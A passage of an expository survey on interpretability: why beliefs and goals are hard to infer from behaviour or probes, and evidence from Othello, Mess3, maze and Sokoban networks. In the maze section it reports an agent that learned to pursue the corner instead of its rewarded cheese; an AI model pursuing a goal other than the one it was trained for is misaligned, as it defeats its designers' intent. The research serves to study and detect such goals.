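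Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out these ones, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring a description's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A planner and a reward together determine a policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short extra step to produce the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into a bad pair. One such pair has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that just follows the policy. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Both are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Simplicity can't separate the correct pair from its reverse either, since reversing both parts adds almost nothing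 to the program.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a language in which these operations are short, which seems a mild assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that a realistic description of a person is more complex than the bad ones. They argue that such a description would need a lot of detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

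They propose adding "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational. For a network, inspection can also rule out some descriptions. If the planner ignores the reward, no internal structure that ranks outcomes steers the choice, so there is no reason to attribute that reward to the network. Reversed pairs are harder to exclude by inspection, because picking the highest score for goodness is the same computation as picking the lowest score for badness. For the grid agent, we can stipulate that a system prefers what it reliably picks. This is less satisfactory for a system that makes systematic mistakes, since someone has to decide which of its choices are mistakes. Decoding the system's beliefs first, as Arghal and colleagues did with their maps, can make that decision less arbitrary.

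The philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson similarly argued, without formal proofs, that several incompatible interpretations of a person can fit all the evidence equally well. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, applies this argument to Chalmers's idea of thought logging, which would translate a system's internal processes into a running list of its beliefs, desires and other attitudes. If several lists make equally good sense of the system, the log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or defend strict constraints, such as ideal rationality. The worry seems sound in principle, but we don't yet know how many interpretations would still fit if we understood a network's internals in detail.

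### Predicting choices in a new setting

An observer who knows the agent's goal is in a better position. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer can see the agent's utility and that the agent picks the best action according to its model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effect of each action in the training environment. They then ask what the agent would do in a new environment.

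One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two in every five patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for one of those two, and B works for both. Each treatment works for one of the other three. B works for more patients overall, so the AI prescribes B.

Suppose that all the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Nothing changes for the first two. The AI may believe that B would now work for two of the other three and A for none, and so choose B. Or it may believe that A would work for all three and B for none, and so choose A. Both beliefs fit its training data and its behaviour, because it has never treated these three patients at that blood pressure. The AI might expect B to cure anywhere from 80 percentage points more patients than A to 40 points fewer.

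The range narrows if we can watch the agent in several environments. It is as wide as possible if the agent knows that something has changed but we don't know what it thinks has changed. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour can never show whether an agent considers its decisions fair, if fairness is defined by how someone would have fared as a member of a different group.

These limits on predicting beliefs and choices assume that the AI's goal is known. If the goal might be anything, the AI's behaviour in training implies nothing about its choice in the new setting. The observer can infer a little by assuming that the goal is close to the measured one. If the AI's own idea of health agrees with the measured marker in at least 90% of the cases where the marker indicates health, the possible advantage of B ranges from −64 to 82 points, so even this strong assumption leaves the choice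 open. I think the result is most useful for showing how much each assumption narrows the predictions.

### Decoders that can find anything

Researchers who decode activations face a different problem, which is that a probe can fit labels that mean nothing. A linear probe has one adjustable weight for each activation and an adjustable constant, so with d activations it has d + 1 numbers to set. Suppose a researcher has recorded the activations x for n statements and given each statement a label y of 1 or −1. To reproduce every label exactly, the probe has to satisfy one equation for each statement:

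w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b = y

Recorded activations, treated as points in d-dimensional space, are in general position when no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. If there are n such points and n is no greater than d + 1, the equations for fitting a linear probe are independent and have a solution for any set of labels, so a linear probe can separate the points however they are labelled.

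The grid agent has two activations, so a linear probe can fit any labels on any three of its four situations, but not every labeling of all four. For example, no linear probe can separate cheese on the right with the lamp off and cheese on the left with the lamp on from the other two situations. The first pair has activations (1, 1) and (1, −3), and the second pair has (−1, −1) and (3, −1). Both pairs have their midpoint at (1, −1), so a straight line with one pair on each side would need to have that midpoint on both sides, which is impossible.

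Many more descriptions fit a large network. With 5,000 activations per statement, a researcher could label 1,000 statements true or false by tossing a coin and still find a linear probe that gets every label right. Perfect accuracy on the training statements is therefore no evidence that the probe has detected a belief.

Testing on new statements catches this mistake, because a probe trained on coin tosses will get about half of the new ones right, but it doesn't catch every kind of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammatical information,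 but a probe that memorises the label for each word will still do well on held-out data, because the same words turn up in new sentences.

They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
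| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger non-linear probe beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on the real task but was much better at memorising noise, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Accounting for memorisation also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but they were more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first.

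However, a random label is not independent of everything the model represents. If the activations identify the word, they carry all the information that the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own method scored 74.48% on a control task. The selectivity measure would have ranked the method last among the probes compared, although another experiment had suggested the opposite. A high control score may therefore reflect the model as well as the probe.

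Researchers now design controls to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other relationship. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases. In a different setting, *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels across whole sequences. On one task with two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones scored at least 99.97%.

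*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead penalises probe complexity directly. It measures how compactly the labels can be described given the activations, so a probe that has to memorise a lot scores badly. The probe therefore doesn't need to be tuned to make it selective.

None of this shows that a probe has found the right property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target. I think that goes too far, because a probe that tracked scientific opinion instead of truth would still do far better on the real labels than on random ones.

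### Causal tests with flexible maps

Steering is supposed to improve on probing by showing what the network uses. A more general version of steering starts with an algorithm that might explain the network, such as "locate the cheese, then go there". Researchers look for a map from the activations to the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as the cheese's location. They run the network on two inputs, take the part of the activations that the map assigns to the variable in one run, and put it into the other run. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm's would under the same swap, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

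The problem is again the choice of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, given a few technical assumptions. The two most important are that, at every layer, different inputs produce different activations and every output can be reached from some setting of the activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself, and supply new activations that lead to the required output, even if the network never computes that variable.

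Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this problem also arises in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names, then picks the person who isn't giving. They tested it on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The maps also reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights.

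Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data. But they scored the maps in their experiments on held-out examples, so the usual kind of held-out data didn't expose the problem. Restricting the map did expose it, because in the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

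A linear map is the right restriction only if networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have clearly non-linear representations. It reports no known example of a large pretrained language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable, which gives some support to the restriction for those models. Testing the decoder on an untrained network is a useful check whether or not the representations are linear. If the decoder works just as well on random weights, its success can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

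Even with restrictions, several explanations may fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two combinations that give 1.

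Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. Many circuits did so without error, and each one they examined had several valid interpretations. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the causal test perfectly, each at more than one location.

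I wouldn't conclude from XOR that large networks have no determinate structure, because its two binary inputs give only four cases, which do little to distinguish one intermediate variable from another. A task with more cases gives more chances to rule out a wrong explanation, but also makes it impossible to list all the explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might either accept explanations that predict the network's behaviour or let us control it, or require explanations to pass several kinds of test. For someone looking for a goal, it may be enough that all the remaining explanations include the same goal, even if they differ on how the network computes everything else.

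### Whether behaving like an agent requires being built like one

A theorem that any sufficiently capable system must contain beliefs and goals would remove much of this difficulty. Scott Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning roughly a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He doubted that anyone could define these terms in a way that made the claim both true and useful.

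John Wentworth asked more specifically whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states is very likely to have an internal world model and a search process. He wants these to be real parts of the system, so proving that it acts *as if* it had a world model wouldn't be enough. Each part would exchange only certain kinds of information with the rest of the system. The search process, for instance, would take in a goal and return a plan.

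The same behaviour can come from very different mechanisms. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which both put a list in order but do so in different ways.

A look-up table that copied an agent exactly would be the obvious counterexample to the idea that agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, but Garrabrant doesn't think it directly refutes the idea. The only practical way to produce such a table might be to have an agent work out the entries, in which case the table's history would include agent-like architecture. Even if that is true, it doesn't much help someone searching the table itself for a goal.

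Limiting the program's size rules out most tables, but a short program needn't be an agent either. In a maze without loops, a program can reach the exit without a map or a plan by always following the left wall. The environments therefore have to be varied enough that simple rules fail. Even then, modelling and planning might be hard to separate. A system could start with a rough plan, repeatedly imagine worlds that fit its observations, and adjust the plan to do better in them. It would never store a single overall model of the world, though it would probably need more computation than a system that did.

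*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sketches a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a program must have, given its length, how long it has run and how well it has performed. The post doesn't define agent structure precisely enough to prove or disprove such a theorem.

### World models that choices reveal

The closest existing results concern world models. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it, whatever the agent's architecture and training. The model can be approximate, but it must be more accurate the closer the agent's choices are to optimal.

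The umbrella example shows roughly how we can infer a model from choices. Suppose we know that staying dry is worth 10 to Ann, and we raise the cost of taking the umbrella until she stops taking it. If she stops at a cost of 2, her credence in rain must be 0.2. The theorem relies on the same kind of inference, but with changes to the environment instead of the cost. It also assumes that we know the utility. If we didn't know what staying dry was worth to Ann, stopping at 2 would fit a credence of 0.5 and a benefit of 4 just as well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that we can't infer both the model and the goal from behaviour without further assumptions.

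A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of smaller ones. According to *Math for AI safety*, an algorithm can work out from such an agent's policy how likely each action is to lead to each result. If the goals have n steps, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes goals four times as long. The method works even for agents that usually fail, but not for agents that only look one step ahead. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) notes that such agents may do well without an accurate model, because a fixed response can be good enough. It also shows that the method generally recovers what would happen if the agent acted differently, but not what would have happened in a particular past case if the agent had acted differently.

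These theorems improve on the assumption that capable systems probably have world models, but they don't solve Wentworth's problem. *Math for AI safety* points out that the first theorem doesn't show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it represents it at all. A huge table that listed the right action for every possible change to the environment would satisfy the theorem. We could extract a causal model from the table's entries, even though no part of the table would be the model. The theorem also assumes a known utility, so it gives no reason to expect a separate representation of the goal.

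The extraction procedure treats the agent as a black box. It needs many runs, and the proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models* allows unlimited exact queries. With access to the agent's internals, a researcher could also decode a model from its activations and check whether it agrees with the one extracted from its choices when the environment changes. She could then edit the decoded model and check whether the agent's choices change for every goal that depends on it. An agent with a separate world model should pass that test, while a look-up table would have to be edited row by row.

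## Small networks whose beliefs can be checked

Researchers have decoded and edited world models in this way, most convincingly in small networks trained on artificial worlds. They can check what they decode from these networks because they know the artificial world's true state at every moment and can use Bayes' rule to compute what an ideal observer would believe after seeing the same inputs as the network.

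*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) points out that a network generally can't work out a hidden state exactly from the inputs it has seen. When those inputs leave the state uncertain, an ideal observer's belief also differs from the true state, so it is fairer to compare the network's beliefs with the ideal observer's credences.

### A network that reads Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

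*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a sequence of symbols such as "C5" and learned to predict the next one. It was never given the rules or the layout of the board, so it had to learn which squares are neighbours from the games. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

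They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board by itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because black and white were the wrong labels. The network predicts both players' moves, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for black and white. The direction for "mine" stands for black on one turn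 and white on the next, much as the meaning of a1 in the grid agent changed with the lamp. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong concept.

Both groups also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their probe's output changed for one square, while Nanda and colleagues added a direction to the activations at each layer. Both groups then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting an error for each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted.

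| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change one disc, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change one disc, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards provide the strongest evidence. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so they can't have appeared in the network's training data, yet it predicted the right moves almost perfectly. The represented board is accurate, affects the output and can be wrong, so it is a strong candidate for a belief-like structure. Such representations don't require a large network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear board representations even in a single-layer transformer.

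### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, suggests that the network works out the state of the board by combining many rules about small parts of it. A person would update the board after every move, which can take up to 60 steps in a row. The network can't do that many steps in a row because it has only eight layers.

One such rule is roughly "if A4 has been played and B4 and C4 aren't empty, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule is often right, but it is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move. The network then usually identifies the correct owner, but only in later layers.

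The network also seems to work out legal moves from the board piece by piece. There are 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, the report found a neuron in the later layers that almost perfectly detects either that pattern or a small group of patterns that includes it. Other neurons mainly track how many moves have been played, which helps because no one can reach a corner in the first few moves.

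The report's best guess is that the network has only a collection of independent rules, though the evidence doesn't rule out a compact algorithm as well. One reader replied that a short program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone watching the processor. Either way, the network can use these rules and still represent the board. It seems to use them to work out who holds each square, and the edits show that its predictions depend on the result. The rules do imply that the network's beliefs about the board may be wrong in unusual positions.

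There is better evidence that the network doesn't rely on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Towards the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But editing the network's board in the second half of the game still worked, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may have several ways of reaching the same answer, and a researcher who found one could easily miss the others.

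Almost all of these findings required running the network. In one partial exception, Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate what the first layer adds to the activations when someone plays on a given square. The result was almost opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 means exactly opposite. The weights therefore show how the network records that a square is filled, but recognizing this requires the direction for "empty", which came from activations.

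### Credences about a hidden state

The moves in Othello determine the board, so an ideal observer who has seen them is always certain what is on each square. Testing for degrees of belief therefore requires a world whose state can't be fully determined from what the network observes.

Imagine a source that is in state A or state B and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each symbol, it keeps its state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. An observer who starts with a credence of 0.5 in A and sees a 1 should update to

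0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The source may then switch, so the observer's credence that it will be in A for the next symbol is

0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.69

Repeating the calculation for a second symbol gives four possible results:

| Symbols seen, in order | Credence in A | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 0, 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
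| 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The order matters because the source may have switched since the earlier symbol. An observer who only counted the 1s would treat the two middle rows alike and make worse predictions.

If there are three hidden states, the observer's three credences add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and each new symbol moves the point according to a fixed rule. The points for all possible sequences form a shape that depends only on the source, and for some sources this shape is a fractal. A researcher can compute this shape before looking at a network.

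In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict symbols from Mess3, a source with three hidden states. They calculated the ideal credences about the hidden state for every input, then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at the last layer to those credences. The mapped activations formed the fractal they had predicted, even though the training data contained only symbols and no information about the hidden states or the ideal credences.

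A linear map is flexible enough that it might have produced the shape by itself, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The team also shuffled the credences among the inputs, a check similar to a control task. This left the target fractal unchanged, but the mapped activations collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

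These controls don't distinguish a credence from a prediction about the next symbol. For the two-state source above, the probability of a 1 is always 0.2 plus 0.7 times the credence in A, so a linear probe can recover either both or neither. The same is true of Mess3.

A second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer has to remember it to predict the third. A network that represented only its next prediction would therefore represent a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 in the same way.

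Shai and colleagues found that the network kept them apart. The distances between its decoded states matched the distances between the ideal credences with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For the distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31. However, they could decode the credences only by combining activations from all the layers.

The decoded credences still depend on which set of hidden states researchers use to describe the source of the symbols. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many sets can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities. They expect networks to track the smallest set, which is plausible, but predicting well doesn't guarantee it.

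### Whether the network uses its credences

Shai and colleagues didn't edit the credences or look for the mechanism that updates them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried steering the Mess3 network. An ordinary regression probe decoded the credences almost perfectly, but moving the activations along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

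The reason lies in how the regression is fitted. If we divide the activations into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the credence / variance of the activations

When the activations hardly vary along a direction, the denominator in the formula for the probe's weight is tiny, so the direction gets a large weight even if it correlates only faintly with the credence. One direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's total squared weight but barely affected the output.

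Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator, which stops these weights from growing so large. Emneby and colleagues tried different constants and kept the one that worked best for steering.

| Probe on the Mess3 network | Decoding error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ordinary probe was therefore much worse at finding what the network uses, even though it was the better decoder. Testing on new sequences didn't reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe. The ridge probe produced a visibly distorted triangle, but steering along its directions changed the predictions roughly as intended. That steering result greatly strengthens the case that the network uses the information. For Mess3, though, steering can't show whether the network uses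 a credence or just a next-symbol prediction, since each determines the other.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, builds up the ideal credences by moving information within the triangle. It cites work that found the same shapes in recurrent networks, which process one symbol at a time. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested small transformers on tasks with too many possibilities to memorise and found that they matched the exact Bayesian answer to within about a thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of similar capacity did far worse, so architecture matters as well as training data.

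Beliefs about more realistic worlds can require far more numbers to represent. A world of ten independent switches has 1,024 possible states, and a full set of credences over them requires 1,023 numbers. If the network treats the switches separately, it needs only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) examines splitting a belief into parts in this way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that exchange information, where each agent's belief is a component of the whole system's belief state.

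### Hidden processes in language models

Language models can also track an artificial process that they first encounter in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they designed themselves. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes could then decode the ideal credences with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer.

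Those figures overstate the result, because the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, or on nothing at all. The useful evidence is that they did better still on the full processes in most cases, and the gap tended to be wider where the theory predicted it would be. For two of the four families of process, the activations also contained more information about the credences than the next-letter probabilities did.

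Balcells and colleagues then inserted different credences into the activations for the last ten letters. In the later layers, this shifted the models' predictions towards what the new credences implied, while random credences didn't. They found the edits by predicting activations from credences. This avoids dividing by the variance of the activations, so their steering shouldn't have the fault that Emneby and colleagues found.

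But the edits could have worked by changing only the part of the credence that determines the next letter's probabilities. In another test, Balcells and colleagues changed the credences while leaving those probabilities the same. The change showed up in later layers, but it is still unclear whether it affects predictions about letters further ahead. The team had also chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for hidden processes in general.

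*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. A teacher model wrote the text while being steered by a hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states, and a student model learned from the text alone. The student's activations contained a noisy version of the ideal credences. However, a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, but had not learned how one leads to the next, came within about 0.08 of the student's R². The student may therefore have succeeded mostly by recognising the current state in the text, and only slightly by knowing which states tend to follow which.

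### Searching without an answer key

All these probes learned from labels that the researchers could compute because they had built the world. No one can calculate an ideal observer's credences for the whole of ordinary text, or even list the hidden states the observer should consider. For worlds as complex as a realistic board game, Shai and colleagues note that the full set of credences would need more dimensions than the network has. The network would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't predict which distinctions it would keep.

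Credences are also not guaranteed to lie along straight directions. A transformer built by hand predicts the two-random-bits source perfectly without representing the credences linearly. Training produced linear representations in these experiments, which is encouraging, but good prediction doesn't require them.

Sparse autoencoders can be used to search without labels. They break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to look for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, since a network might store credences in such shapes. But a triangle could also represent a mixture of three topics or styles, and ordinary text has no true labels to show what the corners stand for. According to the paper, the tools needed to confirm that such a shape represents a belief don't yet exist.

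## Trained agents whose goals can be checked

Researchers can check claims about an agent's goals more easily in a game than in ordinary text, because they choose the game's reward and so know what training encouraged. The agent may still have learned to pursue something else, but in a simple game researchers can list the likely alternatives and test for each one. Even then, they can easily mistake the agent's plan, or its belief about where the goal is, for the goal itself.

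### Where an agent might store a goal

Imagine a thermostat built as a tiny network. It receives the room's temperature T and computes two activations:

cold = max(0, 20 − T)

hot = max(0, T − 20)

The thermostat switches on the heating if "cold" is higher and the air conditioning if "hot" is higher. Its target of 20 degrees is one of its weights. But we could change the formulas to max(0, 60 − 3T) and max(0, 3T − 60), and the thermostat would behave exactly the same way. The number 20 would no longer appear among its weights, and we would have to divide one weight by another to recover the target.

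A probe wouldn't help find the target, because probes learn from differences between inputs and the target is 20 on every input. A probe could learn to read the room's temperature, which varies, from the activations. In any agent with a single fixed goal, a probe would have the same problem finding the goal.

An agent that plans might store its goal as a formula for scoring outcomes. Suppose it imagines where each plan would leave it and scores that position by

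value = −(|x − x_c| + |y − y_c|)

where (x, y) is the agent's final position and (x_c, y_c) is the cheese's. The value is 0 at the cheese and falls by 1 with each square of distance. A researcher who found this formula inside a network could search for the position with the highest value, which would tell her where the agent was trying to go before it moved.

As with the grid agent, she could redirect this one by changing either its goal or its belief. To send it to a ball, she could change its goal by feeding the ball's coordinates into the formula instead of the cheese's. Or she could change its belief by overwriting the cheese's coordinates with the ball's, and the agent would still seek cheese but look for it where the ball is.

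### What the maze agent's channels represent

Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that had learned to pursue something other than its reward. It earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which in training was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

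The agent's choice of direction depends partly on the maze. Three distances predicted it with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance still helped predict the choice when Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An agent that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly would ignore straight lines through walls, so this looks more like an attraction to cheese that appears nearby in the image.

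Each of the eleven channels that track the cheese is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers ran the network on one maze and replaced these channels' activations with those from another. The network's favoured move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, though they must also carry some other information.

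Editing all eleven channels redirected the agent only slightly better than editing one. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of a step along the path to the chosen square was 0.695 with eleven channels edited and 0.647 with one. The agent was hardest to redirect to squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner, so the corner still influenced where it went.

The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations seem closer to a belief about where the cheese is. The edit works like overwriting the cheese's coordinates in the planner above. It changes where the agent's attraction to cheese leads it, but not the attraction itself. When the inserted activations placed the cheese far from the corner, the agent could ignore it, much as it ignores some real cheese. At least part of what determines how strongly cheese attracts the agent must therefore lie outside these channels.

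Another of their experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the result the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding it should have made the agent keener if it represented how much the agent wanted cheese, but not if it represented the presence of cheese, which the agent could already see. The researchers also found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

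They made a similar vector for the corner by altering a maze so that its top right end was higher up. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. It is unclear whether adding the vector makes the corner more attractive or changes where the agent registers the corner to be. These findings all came from running the network, and they don't identify the weights that make cheese or corners attractive.

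### Plans in the Sokoban agent

Sokoban takes more planning than a maze, where an agent can do well by heading roughly the right way and correcting its mistakes. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, but can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The agent earns 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for moving a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

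Several teams have studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well. It has about 1.3 million weights, in three layers that run three times before each move. Its training was "model-free", meaning the designers gave it no built-in way to simulate the game. Yet its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the first image ten times before moving. It also tends to pace around at the start of a level without touching a box, but mostly stops doing so when given extra processing time.

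In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for the agent's plan. For each square, some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next such push. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and they did far better than probes that received the board itself.

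The decoded directions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plans predicted its later behavior better.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and marked only the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

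| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between sets, but their averages were well below those for the probes. The agent also had to work out most of the long route itself. An edit counted as successful only if the agent finished the level, so in those cases the boxes still ended up on the targets. The edits changed the agent's plan but apparently not its goal.

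### Reading the plan from single channels

The plan is even easier to read than the probes suggested. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined all 96 channels in a network with the same design and found that 59 of them store routes. A channel for "box moves down", for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves, while others hold later moves. The agent can therefore plan to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later.

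The researchers then stopped particular channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the route channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

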